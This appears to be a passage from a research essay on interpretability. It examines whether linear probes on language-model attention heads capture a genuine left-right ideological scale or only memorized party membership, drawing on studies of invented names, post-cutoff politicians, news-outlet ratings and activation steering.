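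These features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, the model made up facts about a player who doesn't exist. Part of the effect comes through the attention heads that fetch facts from a name. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to names the model knew.

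Ideology probes read attention heads at the end of the prompt. If those heads attend less to an unfamiliar name, they pass on less of what the model has stored about it. A probe's poor result on an obscure politician could then mean either that the model has stored nothing about the politician or that the heads did not retrieve what it has stored. Recording the activations at the last token of the name would avoid this problem.

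Another way to find out would be to strengthen the "known" feature on the European names. If the probe became more accurate, the model must already have had the information. If the probe's predictions only spread out further without becoming more accurate, the model would be making up positions, as it made up facts about the player. Nobody seems to have tried this on politicians.

Researchers who compare a probe's results across levels of prominence should report both how often it picks the correct party and how well it orders members of the same party by ideology. If the probe reads only party, it should fail to order these members at every level of prominence. If it uses finer information, it should order the famous members best, and this ordering should weaken as prominence falls before the separation between parties does, because party is among the easiest facts to retrieve.

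A probe might also rely on fame. If the best-known House Democrats tend to come from the left of their party, a probe could learn to treat strong recognition of a Democrat as a sign of left-wing views. Correlating its predictions with the recognition scores, separately for each party, would reveal this.

### What a probe makes of an invented name

A model should not assign an ideology to a made-up name. Before an experiment on Spanish politics, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, checked whether gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did so. They asked it 20 questions about each of the leaders of Spain's three main parties, two invented politicians and one meaningless code. The model always recognized the leaders and named the correct party. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), its median answers were 3 for the Socialist Pedro Sánchez, 8 for the conservative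 Alberto Núñez Feijóo and 9 for Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox. It never recognized the invented politicians, "Darío Ventosal Brumet" and "Lucía Montalvo Cendral", and gave neither a party nor a position for them.

A probe produces a score for any name, even an invented one, whereas a model can decline to answer. If invented names carry no political information, their scores should be roughly the same. They needn't be near zero, because the words of the prompt also affect the activations.

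In practice the scores would probably vary somewhat, since names give clues about the people who have them. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, had language models infer ethnicity from the names and locations in US voter files. The best were right 83.8% of the time, and removing the location made almost no difference. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill gaps in sentences with one of two first names. The models' choices depended on the gender a name suggests and, less strongly, on the age and race it suggests.

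Such hints help predict ideology in American politics. When the 116th Congress first met, 106 of its 127 women were Democrats, while most of its men were Republicans. A predictor based only on each member's sex would correlate with party at about 0.34 and, if sex made no difference within the parties, with the DW-NOMINATE ranking at about 0.30. Adding ethnicity should raise these correlations further. So a probe could reach 0.3 on people the model has never encountered by using only the hints in their names.

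Elbouanani and colleagues ran the closest existing test, although it measured sentiment rather than ideology. They inserted the names of 1,319 real politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. The models tended to rate the same sentence more favourably when it named a left-wing or centrist politician than when it named a right-wing or far-right one. They then replaced every politician with an invented person of the same sex, birth year and country.

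The political differences largely disappeared with invented names. The remaining differences were small, with women's names scoring slightly above average (+0.03), men's slightly below (−0.01), and Russian and non-Western names lower. Because the left-wing politicians in the sample included more women, the invented names were still weakly linked to ideology.

The same design would work for an ideology probe. Researchers could invent a name for each of the 552 lawmakers that suggests the same sex, age and ethnic background, run the invented names through the usual prompt, and correlate the probe's predictions with the real lawmakers' scores. This would show how accurate the probe can be using only hints in the names. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that most of the original 0.854 had to come from stored knowledge, while 0.6 would make the probes much less impressive, because the hints alone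 could account for much of their accuracy.

The invented names would need checking, because a made-up "Daniel Kennedy" carries the associations of a Democratic dynasty, and many ordinary combinations of first and last names belong to a real official. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest screening invented names for political associations. The recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found could help catch names that the model connects with a real person. No one seems to have published such a control for an ideology probe.

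### Giving an invented politician some opinions

An invented name is much more useful when the prompt also gives the politician's opinions. A researcher could write that Martin Hallowell, a politician in the United States, wants to raise taxes on high incomes, expand public health insurance and ban assault rifles, and end the prompt with the usual "In 2019, Martin Hallowell said that". A probe trained only on real politicians' names would score the prompt.

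The model has stored nothing about Hallowell, so the description is its only source of information about him. If the probe places him on the left, it must be responding to something that real names and described opinions have in common. That could still be party, because the model might infer that Hallowell is a Democrat and the probe might detect only that. To rule this out, the prompts should include views that differ in degree, combinations of views that fit neither party, and party labels that conflict with the views.

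| Description of the invented politician | If the probe reads only party | If the model uses a common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two Democrats, one with moderate views and one with far-left views | Nearly the same score for both | The moderate further right |
| A Democrat with conservative views on most issues | The score of a typical Democrat | Clearly to the right of a typical Democrat |
| No party, liberal on taxes and conservative on immigration | Whichever party the model guesses | Near the middle |

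The possibility that the probe adds up many separate facts is harder to rule out. Descriptions could activate the same features as stored facts do, such as "supports gun control", and the probe would then add those up too. Testing unfamiliar issues would help. Suppose the prompt says only that Hallowell wants his town to buy back its privately owned water company. Few members of Congress are known for their views on this, so the probe is unlikely to have learned a weight for it. If the probe still puts Hallowell to the left of a rival who wants to keep the company private, the model has probably inferred where the opinion falls on the left-right scale.

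The probe could also be responding to political words rather than to the person. The phrase "ban assault rifles" could shift the activations no matter who holds the view. A good control would describe two people with opposite opinions in one prompt, then end it with the first person's name in one version and the second's in the other. Since the description is the same in both versions, the score should change only if the model has connected each set of opinions with the right person.

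Every name should also be paired with every set of opinions, so that hints about sex or ethnicity cancel out. Yeste and colleagues used a design like this in their main experiment. They took 1,075 posts from X by the three Spanish leaders, removed the leaders' and parties' names, and had gpt-oss-20b judge each post while playing the part of 300 different people, chosen to suit the post's topic. The model saw each post without an author and under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it. Since the text stayed the same, any change in the judgement had to come from the name.

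On a scale from −1 to 1, naming a leader lowered average support for a post by 0.10 for Sánchez and for Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Abascal. Support fell least when the named politician had written the post, and most when the post clearly didn't fit them, for instance when it attacked their own government. These groups contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The model seems to have used the name and the content together. An ideology probe would show whether it also does so when estimating the speaker's political position.

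A probe trained on text could provide a second measurement. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes one for Llama-3.1-8B, trained to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their tweets. Given one tweet from each party, it scores the Republican's tweet higher about 93.5% of the time. Researchers could apply this probe and a name-trained one to the same invented politicians. Matching rankings would be better evidence for a common scale than either ranking alone.

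As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this test with an ideology probe trained on names, with or without conflicting party labels. The test needs no new data and only modest computing power, and we would learn more about the common scale from it than from adding the real names of another legislature.

### Politicians who arrived after the training cutoff

Unlike invented politicians, real newcomers later cast votes that provide a true score. Llama-2's pretraining data end in September 2022, so someone who entered politics in 2024 should be absent from them. Legislators first elected in November 2026 would be absent from the training data of nearly every model that researchers have probed. They won't have DW-NOMINATE scores until they vote in the new Congress, so no existing model can have memorized those scores.

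However, new members of Congress have usually been in public life already. Sarah McBride of Delaware won a House seat in November 2024, but she had been a state senator since 2021 and had spoken at the 2016 Democratic convention, so Llama-2 could easily have stored her party. Members who first won in November 2022 are an even worse choice for this model, because most of them had won their primaries by the time its pretraining data ends.

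Cutoff dates are also inexact. Meta fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on some data from as late as July 2023. Ferrando and colleagues tested their recognition features on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff. The "unknown" feature was active more often on these titles, as expected, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the titles could have been in the training data.

So a date alone doesn't establish that a model doesn't know someone. Researchers would have to check each newcomer with factual questions and recognition features, and set aside those the model already knows. The remaining group would be smaller and might have an uneven mix of parties, which would change the expected score. If three-quarters of the group belonged to one party, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members within each party at random would score about 0.56, compared with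 0.75 if the parties were equal in size.

A probe given only the names of these remaining newcomers should do no better than it does on invented twins. A higher score would be a reason to suspect a leak, because neither a common scale nor stored party membership can supply missing information. Researchers could then add a few positions from each newcomer's campaign website, leaving out the party, and later compare the probe's predictions with how the person votes. This would measure the probe's accuracy, including among members of the same party, whereas tests on invented politicians can only show whether the score moves in a sensible direction.

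Kim and colleagues tested whether they could steer Llama-2's writing about events after its cutoff, but neither they nor Nourji applied their probes to politicians who emerged after it.

Even for well-known politicians, a model's information stops at its training cutoff. Yeste and colleagues compared the preferences of simulated left, centre and right-wing audiences with 48 monthly Spanish polls from 2022 to 2026. In every poll up to the model's cutoff in June 2024, the audiences ranked the three leaders in the same order as real respondents did. From 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents. A probe on an old model might likewise reflect a politician's former position.

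### Party switchers and successive models

This makes politicians who have switched parties especially useful. Tulsi Gabbard represented Hawaii as a Democrat in the 116th Congress, so she should be one of the 552 lawmakers in the original experiment. Her voting record from that Congress is fixed, but she left the Democratic Party in October 2022, just after Llama-2's pretraining data end, joined the Republicans in October 2024, and became director of national intelligence under Donald Trump in 2025.

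If a probe reads a stored copy of her voting score, she should stay in about the same place in older and newer models. If it reads her current party or reputation, she should be among the Democrats in Llama-2 and well to the right in a model trained on text from 2025. She could also move if the probe reads a common scale, because the newer model would have newer information about her. A move would therefore be evidence against a memorized score, but it would not show whether the probe reads a common scale or stored party membership.

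Scores from different models are not directly comparable because each model needs its own probe. Researchers could leave Gabbard out of each probe's training data and compare her rank among the other 551 lawmakers across models. Some ranks will shift just because the models differ, and lawmakers whose politics stayed the same would show how large those shifts tend to be. One person is very little evidence, so researchers could add Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, who left the Democrats to become independents in December 2022 and May 2024, though neither joined the Republicans.

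The same comparison works for a politician who was unknown when one model was trained and famous by the time of the next. The probe should find the politician's ideological position in the newer model but produce no more than a guess from the name in the older one. This would confirm that the probe depends on stored information, but comparing two snapshots would reveal little about what the model learned first.

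Researchers could study the steps in between with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and versions of the models saved during training. They could search the data for a politician's name instead of relying on a cutoff date, then probe successive versions as mentions accumulate. If the model learns party first and finer details later, the probe should first place newcomers in the right party and only later order them correctly within it. Neither this experiment nor the one with party switchers seems to have been published.

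## News outlets: transfer, stored ratings and telling names

News outlets such as CNN and Fox News have no voting record in Congress, so they have no DW-NOMINATE scores for a model to memorize. Kim and colleagues therefore used outlets for their strongest reply to the worry that the probes only decode memorized voting scores. They applied the probes they had fitted to lawmakers, without retraining, to the 400 most popular outlets in a set of published slant ratings, and the predictions agreed well with the ratings.

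### The transfer experiment

The prompt asked the model to "Generate a statement from a news source in the United States" and supplied the opening words "[OUTLET] reported that". It didn't mention politics, so any political information had to come from the outlet's name. Kim and colleagues recorded the 32 attention heads that had best predicted lawmakers' scores, applied each head's existing probe, and averaged the predictions. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

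| Model | Lawmakers | News outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.885 | 0.720 |

The outlet figures are more trustworthy than the lawmaker figures in one way. The researchers fixed the heads and weights before looking at any outlet, so picking the best of many heads can't have inflated the result. With 400 outlets, the 95% interval for Llama-2 is about 0.76 to 0.83.

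Vicuna has the highest score on lawmakers and the lowest on outlets. Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat are fine-tuned from the same base model, so they should have stored much the same information about outlets. Some of what Vicuna's probes use may therefore apply only to lawmakers.

### How Ad Fontes rates an outlet

The ratings come from Ad Fontes Media, a company that charts news sources by political bias and reliability. *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (Otero, 2021) describes the procedure. Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, read an article and score it separately. They then compare scores, discuss any large differences, and average the results. An online outlet needs at least 15 rated articles, and strongly slanted articles count for more in its overall score. Bias scores run from −42 (left) to +42 (right), and Kim and colleagues rescaled them to run from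 −1 to 1.

Ad Fontes defines this scale by the positions of American politicians. Republican Party leaders mark the boundary between "skews right" and "hyper-partisan right", at +18, and Democratic leaders mark the boundary at −18. A probe that measured only how close an outlet is to either party would match much of the scale by construction.

A score near zero can mean that an outlet is centrist, takes no position, or balances opposing views. In a reply published by Poynter (2023), Ad Fontes discussed why the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* sits closer to the middle of its chart than *The Wall Street Journal*. Most of the *Journal* articles in the sample showed little bias, but several with a strong right-wing slant pulled the overall score to the right. A probe that detected outlets' reputations might well put these two in the opposite order, which would be an error when measured against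 Ad Fontes's scores.

### What the transfer rules out

The transfer from politicians to outlets shows that the probes don't only decode stored DW-NOMINATE scores, because the correlation would then be near zero. It also limits which separate facts the probes could be adding up, since facts such as committee seats and caucus membership apply only to lawmakers and can't help sort outlets. The probes must be using something the model stores about both politicians and outlets.

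The model might have memorized the Ad Fontes ratings too, but that alone would not explain the result. The probes' training data included no outlet ratings, so a stored rating could affect their output only if the model encoded it in the same direction as whatever the probes had learned to detect from lawmakers.

A direction that means "associated with Republicans" remains a good candidate. Journalists call both Rand Paul and Fox News conservative, and they often report which politicians an outlet favours. Such a direction could sort outlets into a few groups without ordering the outlets inside each group. The party-only baseline extends to any number of such groups. If group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the outlets, the expected correlation is

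$$\rho = 1 - \sum_i p_i^3 .$$

Two equal groups would give 0.75, and three equal groups (close to the Democrats, close to neither party, close to the Republicans) would give 0.89. All three published correlations are below 0.89. A real probe would put some outlets in the wrong group, so it might need to capture some finer ordering to reach 0.798, but we can't tell from a single overall correlation whether it captures any.

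I think an association shared by senators and newspapers is more general than a list of party members. That is a fair point in favor of the common scale, and it makes the outlet experiment the best evidence so far against simple memorization. The experiment doesn't show whether the shared quantity is ideology or closeness to a party, or how finely the model distinguishes degrees of it.

### What models recall about outlets

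Published ratings are easy to find online. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, the company has now rated over 4,770 sources, and anyone can look up individual ratings on its chart. It had rated nearly 1,000 by September 2021, a year before the cutoff for Llama-2's pretraining data. Another rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), publishes its ratings as text, such as "Left-Center Bias" for CNN.

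Several teams have prompted models to rate outlets from a name or web address. Their results again show what the models can recall, not what the probes detect.

Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, tested two of the models that Kim and colleagues had probed. Given only a web address, Llama-2-7b-chat matched MBFC's label of left, centre or right for 86.7% of outlets, and Mistral-7b-instruct for 86.9%. Always answering "centre" would have scored 42.7%. This test excluded outlets with a mild slant. With those outlets included and five labels to choose from, both models dropped to 50.5%. The table shows where Llama-2 went wrong.

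| MBFC's label | Share that Llama-2 labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Left | 66% |
| Left-centre | 15% |
| Centre | 78% |
| Right-centre | 16% |
| Right | 83% |

Llama-2 seems to recall clear cases well and mild slants badly. The two models' results are nearly identical on almost every measure, which is surprising for models from different companies and is one reason for caution.

Mujahid and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 for Fox News's stance on 16 policy areas, from abortion to military spending. The model's answer was "right" for all 16, and most of its explanations began with almost the same words about the network's conservative reputation. This is only one example, but the model seems to have retrieved one general label and applied it to every issue.

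GPT-4 likewise makes broad distinctions better than fine ones. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs left, right, and center*, gave it the web addresses of 5,877 sources and asked it to rate each on a seven-point scale. Its ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.89, but it declined to rate about two-thirds of the sources, especially those near the centre. Within camps, the correlation was 0.12 on the left, 0.43 on the right and 0.61 in the centre. Some of this drop is inevitable, because the left and right camps each contain only two of MBFC's seven levels, but GPT-4 could still barely tell the left from the far left.

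GPT-4 called The Economist centre-right, whereas MBFC has it in the centre and both AllSides (a third rating service) and Ad Fontes place it slightly to the left. GPT-4 therefore did not simply repeat a published rating in this case. When asked for its reasons, it mentioned the magazine's support for free markets and for some socially liberal positions.

Credibility ratings follow the same pattern. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models correctly classified over 90% of the sources that MBFC rates as high or low in credibility, but two of the models called most medium-credibility sources unreliable.

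### Smaller and local outlets

Kim and colleagues tested only popular outlets, so their correlations may not hold for obscure ones. Hernandes and Corsi found that GPT-4's correlation with MBFC was 0.64 for the least popular quarter of websites and peaked at 0.91 for the second most popular quarter. It fell to 0.77 for the most popular quarter, perhaps because people disagree more about famous outlets. Mujahid and colleagues trained classifiers on GPT-3.5's answers and found that the best one's errors clustered among less popular and non-American outlets.

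Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, got a different result for credibility. They asked nine models to rate 7,523 websites. The models were less likely to rate unpopular sites, but for the sites they did rate, accuracy had no clear link to popularity. The models' ratings agreed with one another much more (0.79 on average) than with human experts' ratings (0.50), so the models probably share an impression of each outlet that differs from the experts' ratings.

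Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Since a probe scores every name, researchers would have to check separately whether the model recognizes an outlet, as with obscure politicians.

Local outlets pose a further problem because their slant may be hard to define. An expert told Poynter (2021) that rating local news for bias makes little sense because these outlets respond to communities with different politics. If a probe did badly on local papers, the ratings might be part of the reason.

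### A related study of activations

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models screenshots of the same news articles under the names of eight outlets and measured the credibility they assigned to the source. A simple probe separated high-credibility from low-credibility outlets perfectly at every layer, even the first, where a model has hardly processed the name. The probe had just learned to recognize the eight names, and it could also learn random labels attached to them with 64% accuracy.

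Liao and Cao then trained probes, leaving out one outlet at a time. The probes worked best at layer 19 of 28, where they explained 79% of the variance in the model's credibility judgements. This fits research on recall, which found that retrieval takes several layers. Using a direction found with the eight outlets to alter the model's activations also changed its judgements of seven others, including NPR and InfoWars, but only 61% as strongly.

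So a model can use the same direction for the reputations of many outlets. But credibility is different from political slant, and the study doesn't show that outlets and politicians share a direction.

### When the name reveals the slant

A reader who has never heard of *The American Conservative* or *The Progressive* can guess the politics of both. RedState is nearly as obvious to anyone who knows that red is the Republican colour. A model could place these outlets correctly from the words in their names, without having stored anything about them.

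Other outlets' names give no clue to their politics. *It's All Relative* (2023) describes Daily Kos and Townhall as openly partisan, the first liberal and the second conservative, but someone unfamiliar with them could not tell from the names which was which. The names also don't indicate that the *New York Post* is to the right of *The New York Times*, or *The Washington Times* to the right of *The Washington Post*. Vox is the name of both a left-leaning American news site and Spain's radical-right party.

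A neutral name can also lead a model to the wrong organization. Five of the nine models that Yang and Menczer tested attributed aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, to the Animal Legal Defense Fund. The same could happen with America's Voice, which is the name of both a right-wing broadcaster and a liberal group that campaigns for immigrants.

Telling names probably explain little of the transfer result. Suppose one outlet in ten has a telling name, and these are the most extreme outlets, split evenly between the two sides. A predictor that used only the names would score $1 - (0.05^3 + 0.9^3 + 0.05^3)$, or about 0.27, by the formula above. If one outlet in five had such a name, the predictor would score 0.49. Far too few of the 400 most popular outlets have names this clear to produce a correlation of 0.798.

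Researchers could check by removing the telling names and recalculating the correlation. To decide which names to remove, they could ask people who don't know the outlets to guess each one's slant from its name. They could also replace a telling name with an abbreviation or social media handle. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) points out that a model must link variants such as "NYT" and "@nytimes" to have consistent preferences among news sources. If *The American Conservative* kept its position when the prompt called it "TAC", the probe would have to be using stored knowledge, provided the model recognized the abbreviation.

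### Tests that would separate the readings

Kim and colleagues report one outlet correlation per model. The obvious next step is to calculate it separately for outlets that Ad Fontes rates left of zero and those it rates right of zero. With 200 outlets on each side, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.51, precise enough to be useful.

However, a positive result would be weaker evidence than a within-party correlation among politicians. A senator either is or isn't a Republican, but an outlet can be more or less close to the party, so a probe that read only closeness to the Democrats could still put MSNBC to the left of Reuters. Such a probe should misplace outlets to the left of the party. For example, it might place *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine that often attacks Democratic leaders for being too moderate, closer to the centre than MSNBC, whereas a left–right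 scale should place it further left. Outlets that criticize Republican leaders from the right would provide the same test.

Researchers could also measure party association directly. Yang and Menczer used a score based on who shares an outlet's links on Twitter, from −1 (only registered Democrats) to +1 (only registered Republicans). The partial correlation between the probe's predictions and the Ad Fontes ratings, controlling for this score, would show whether the probe contains anything beyond party association. The test needs many outlets because audience scores and slant ratings are closely related.

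If the model uses one scale for both politicians and outlets, the probe should not only rank outlets correctly but also give an outlet rated +18 by Ad Fontes roughly the same score as a mainstream Republican. Republican leaders sit at +18 on the Ad Fontes scale, which becomes 0.43 after dividing by 42, not far from the average House Republican's DW-NOMINATE score of about 0.51. Because the two prompts differ, researchers would first need to subtract the probe's score for each prompt with no name in it.

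Testing the probe on obscure outlets with neutral names would show how much its results depend on stored knowledge. MSNBC allows a similar test because it renamed itself MS NOW in November 2025. Llama-2 can't have learned the new name, so its probe should place MSNBC on the left and give MS NOW no clear position. But all of the readings predict this, as they do for unknown politicians.

Invented outlets, like invented politicians, can help show whether a probe finds ideology or remembered facts, if the prompt describes their views. A researcher could write that the *Harwick Courier* has called for higher taxes on the rich and a ban on new oil drilling, then end the prompt with "The Harwick Courier reported that". Giving the same views to an outlet called the *Harwick Conservative* would show whether the probe's output depends on the name or the description. The prompt could also say that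 the paper endorsed candidates from the party that its views don't fit, which would be like giving an invented politician a conflicting party label.

Outlets that have changed their slant provide a test with real names. In February 2025, Jeff Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post*, announced that its opinion pages would promote personal liberties and free markets. A probe on Llama-2 should not detect any resulting shift to the right, but a probe on a newer model might. Ad Fontes's published rating may lag behind the shift because its sample mixes old and new articles, so researchers should compare the probe with ratings of articles from after the change.

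Older changes in a paper's politics allow a test within a single model. The *New York Post* was liberal until Rupert Murdoch bought it in 1976, and then became conservative. Researchers could begin the prompt with "In 1970, the New York Post reported that" and then change the year to 1990. A fixed label attached to the name would give the same score both times. If the score moved right by more than it did for papers whose politics stayed the same, the model would have to be combining the name with the date to determine the paper's politics.

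## Whether the same direction works on text that names nobody

A probe that only decodes facts stored under politicians' names should give meaningless scores to a paragraph on immigration that names nobody. If the scores make sense, the model must handle arguments and politicians in partly the same way, as it seems to do with outlets and politicians. But phrases such as "pro-life" and "gun safety" each belong to one side of American politics, so a direction that represented only "Republican" could also respond to them.

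### Scoring essays token by token

Kim and colleagues had their models write essays on policy issues and applied the lawmaker probes, without retraining, to every token of the answer. If $x^{(i,t)}_{\ell,h}$ is a head's activation after $t$ tokens of essay $i$, the score at that point is

$$\hat y^{(i,t)}_{\ell,h} = \hat\theta_{\ell,h}^{\top}x^{(i,t)}_{\ell,h},$$

where the weights $\hat\theta_{\ell,h}$ come from the experiment with lawmakers' names.

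They print excerpts from two Mistral essays, scored with one of the model's best heads. The scores are liberal where the essays describe the benefits of immigration or a woman's right to decide about her own body, and conservative where they describe problems caused by immigration or call abortion the ending of a human life. Since each essay presents both sides, the probe can't be responding to the topic alone.

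Kim and colleagues report that many other examples looked similar, but they leave a systematic evaluation to future work, so nobody knows how often the scores are wrong. Researchers could have people label a few hundred sentences as liberal or conservative without seeing the scores, then check how well the labels match the scores.

The averages over a larger set of essays are harder to trust. Each model wrote 90 essays on nine issues, with no instruction to take a side. The mean scores were 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna, all slightly to the right of zero. But when the same models wrote short opinion statements on the same issues, the ratings were liberal on average. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the conflict. The format of a text could also shift all of its scores by a similar amount, in which case zero would not mean "neutral" for an essay. I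 would therefore put more weight on changes within an essay than on its average.

### Steering what the model writes

The essay scores show only what an observer can read from the model. To find out whether the direction affects the model's writing, Kim and colleagues added it to the activations while the model generated text:

$$x^{(\alpha)}_{\ell,h} = x_{\ell,h} + \alpha\,\hat\sigma_{\ell,h}\,\hat\theta_{\ell,h}.$$

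Here $\hat\sigma_{\ell,h}$ estimates how much the head's activations normally vary, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Negative values of $\alpha$ should push the text to the left and positive values to the right. The researchers made this change at every generated token, in the $K$ heads that best predicted lawmakers' scores.

Each model was prompted for a statement about an issue and given the opening "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that". The three models each wrote one essay for every combination of nine issues, six values of $K$ and seven values of $\alpha$ between −30 and 30, for a total of 1,134 essays. Stronger steering mostly produced nonsense.

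GPT-4o rated each essay's ideology on a seven-point scale. To check the ratings, ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of the Llama-2 essays, and their averages agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation 0.91). In the printed instructions to GPT-4o, 7 is the liberal end of the scale, but in the analysis the liberal end is 1. Kim and colleagues presumably reversed the ratings, since the sample essays move in the direction they report.

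With 64 or more steered heads, the correlation between steering strength ($\alpha$) and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Each figure appears to come from 189 essays, enough to rule out chance. Steering strength explains about 37% of the variance in rated slant for Llama-2 and about 15% for the other two, so it only roughly predicts an essay's slant. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and only weakly on free speech and trust in science.

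The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In Llama-2, changing heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540, while changing heads in the last 11 gave −0.022, even though some of those late heads predict lawmakers' scores well. A head can apparently contain political information that doesn't affect what the model writes. Five of Vicuna's ten best heads are in the late layers, compared with one of Llama-2's, which may be why Vicuna had the most accurate probes but the weakest steering.

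Steering shows that the direction contains something the model uses when it writes about politics. It doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy on names comes from the same thing. Suppose the weights are a sum, $\hat\theta = s + n$, in which $s$ affects political writing and $n$ only helps to recognize particular politicians. The prediction for a lawmaker is then

$$\hat\theta^{\top}x = s^{\top}x + n^{\top}x.$$

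Steering adds both $s$ and $n$ to the activations, but only $s$ changes the text. Steering can therefore succeed even if $n$ produced most of the 0.854 correlation for lawmakers.

We should expect some overlap, because the original prompts stopped just as the model was about to write a politician's statement. The heads at that point should contain whatever helps the model continue in that politician's voice. The steering prompt calls for a similar continuation, so adding the direction may simply make the model write as a typical Republican or Democrat would.

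### Two events after the training cutoff

The nine issues are familiar, and Llama-2's training data must have included many partisan arguments about each. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the steering with two events from after its training, the United Auto Workers strike of September 2023 and the ADVANCE Act, a law supporting nuclear energy that was signed in 2024. Before steering, they asked Llama-2 about each event, and it either replied that it had no information or gave a made-up answer.

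They then gave Llama-2 the facts, using GPT-4o to summarize a Wikipedia article on each event as neutral bullet points. Llama-2 wrote 21 essays about each summary. Steering strength correlated with rated slant at 0.479 for the ADVANCE Act and 0.470 for the strike. With so few essays, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.05 to 0.75.

Llama-2's output described the strike as part of a struggle for workers' rights when the model was steered left and called it unnecessary when steered right. Its output on the ADVANCE Act supported the law in both cases, citing help for communities harmed by pollution when steered left and less reliance on Russia and China when steered right.

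The direction can therefore influence what the model writes about an event it has no stored opinions on. But strikes, unions and nuclear power were all in the training data, and the prompt supplied everything else, so Llama-2 only had to apply familiar partisan arguments to new facts. The test also used events rather than people, so we can't infer from it what a name probe would do with a politician who emerged after the cutoff.

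### Judging bias and choosing a candidate

Zhang tested whether steering along the lawmaker direction changes how models do other political tasks. For the first task, gpt-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements on six issues, including abortion and military aid to Ukraine, in the style of 40 members of Congress. Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 then judged whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative, while Zhang varied the steering strength and the number of steered heads.

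Llama-2 called most of the statements conservative when it was steered left, and most of the same statements liberal when it was steered right. Zhang compares this to a shift in point of view, in which moving the model left puts everything else further to its right. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average label. A negative value indicates this reversal.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
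|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Zhang reports coding "conservative" as −2 and "liberal" as +2, which would make the reversal a positive correlation. But the table's caption and a diagram of Llama-2's labels both support the description in the text, so the analysis probably used the opposite coding.

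The values close to −1 also look stronger than they are. Each correlation uses only seven points, one average for each steering strength, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant, and five of the 15 do not. Averaging over 240 statements removes most of the noise, so even a small, steady shift in the labels can produce a correlation near −1.

Llama-3.1 mostly moved the opposite way, labeling more statements liberal when steered left. If steering changes a model's point of view, it's unclear why that would happen in only some models. Steering may instead make the word "liberal" or "conservative" a more likely answer whatever the statement says. Zhang could test this by asking the same question about sentences with no political content, such as a weather report, and could also check whether the statements kept their left-to-right order as the labels shifted.

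In the second task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Models playing a liberal almost always chose Biden, however strongly Zhang steered them. Those playing a conservative were less consistent, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction, but Zhang calls the effect weak and inconsistent in a 2026 thesis that reports the same experiments.

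This result is some evidence against the idea that the direction represents only party. Republicans usually vote for the Republican candidate, so steering along a direction that represented only party should have changed the vote easily. However, the instruction had already told the model which side it was on, and Zhang suggests that this may have left little for steering to change. Safety training may also have made the models cautious about elections. A fairer test would leave out the instruction and measure the probability of each candidate's name.

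Besides portraits, the thesis applies the name-trained probe to 25,000 ordinary photographs. City crowds, public transport and Pride symbols got liberal scores, while cattle, cowboys and petrol stations got conservative ones. Zhang presents these as suggestive examples, not as a measurement. They show that the direction responds to images without politicians, but a photograph of cattle expresses no view on policy, so the probe is probably picking up the kinds of places and people that the training data associates with each party.

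### Probes trained on text

Researchers can train a probe on political text instead of names. *The Amplifying Mirror* used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. It trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to predict the tweet author's party from the activations at the tweet's last token.

At layer 18, the probe ranked a Republican's tweet above a Democrat's about 93.5% of the time, a cross-validated AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.935. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The earliest layers reached only 0.53 to 0.70, which suggests that individual words aren't enough to tell the parties apart and the model has to process the text first.

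This probe may rely on who wrote the tweets, even though it never received politicians' names as labelled inputs. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets in the same fold. If the split was random, the probe could have learned to recognize individual members from a hashtag, home state or turn of phrase, much as BERT could have from names in the congressional hearings.

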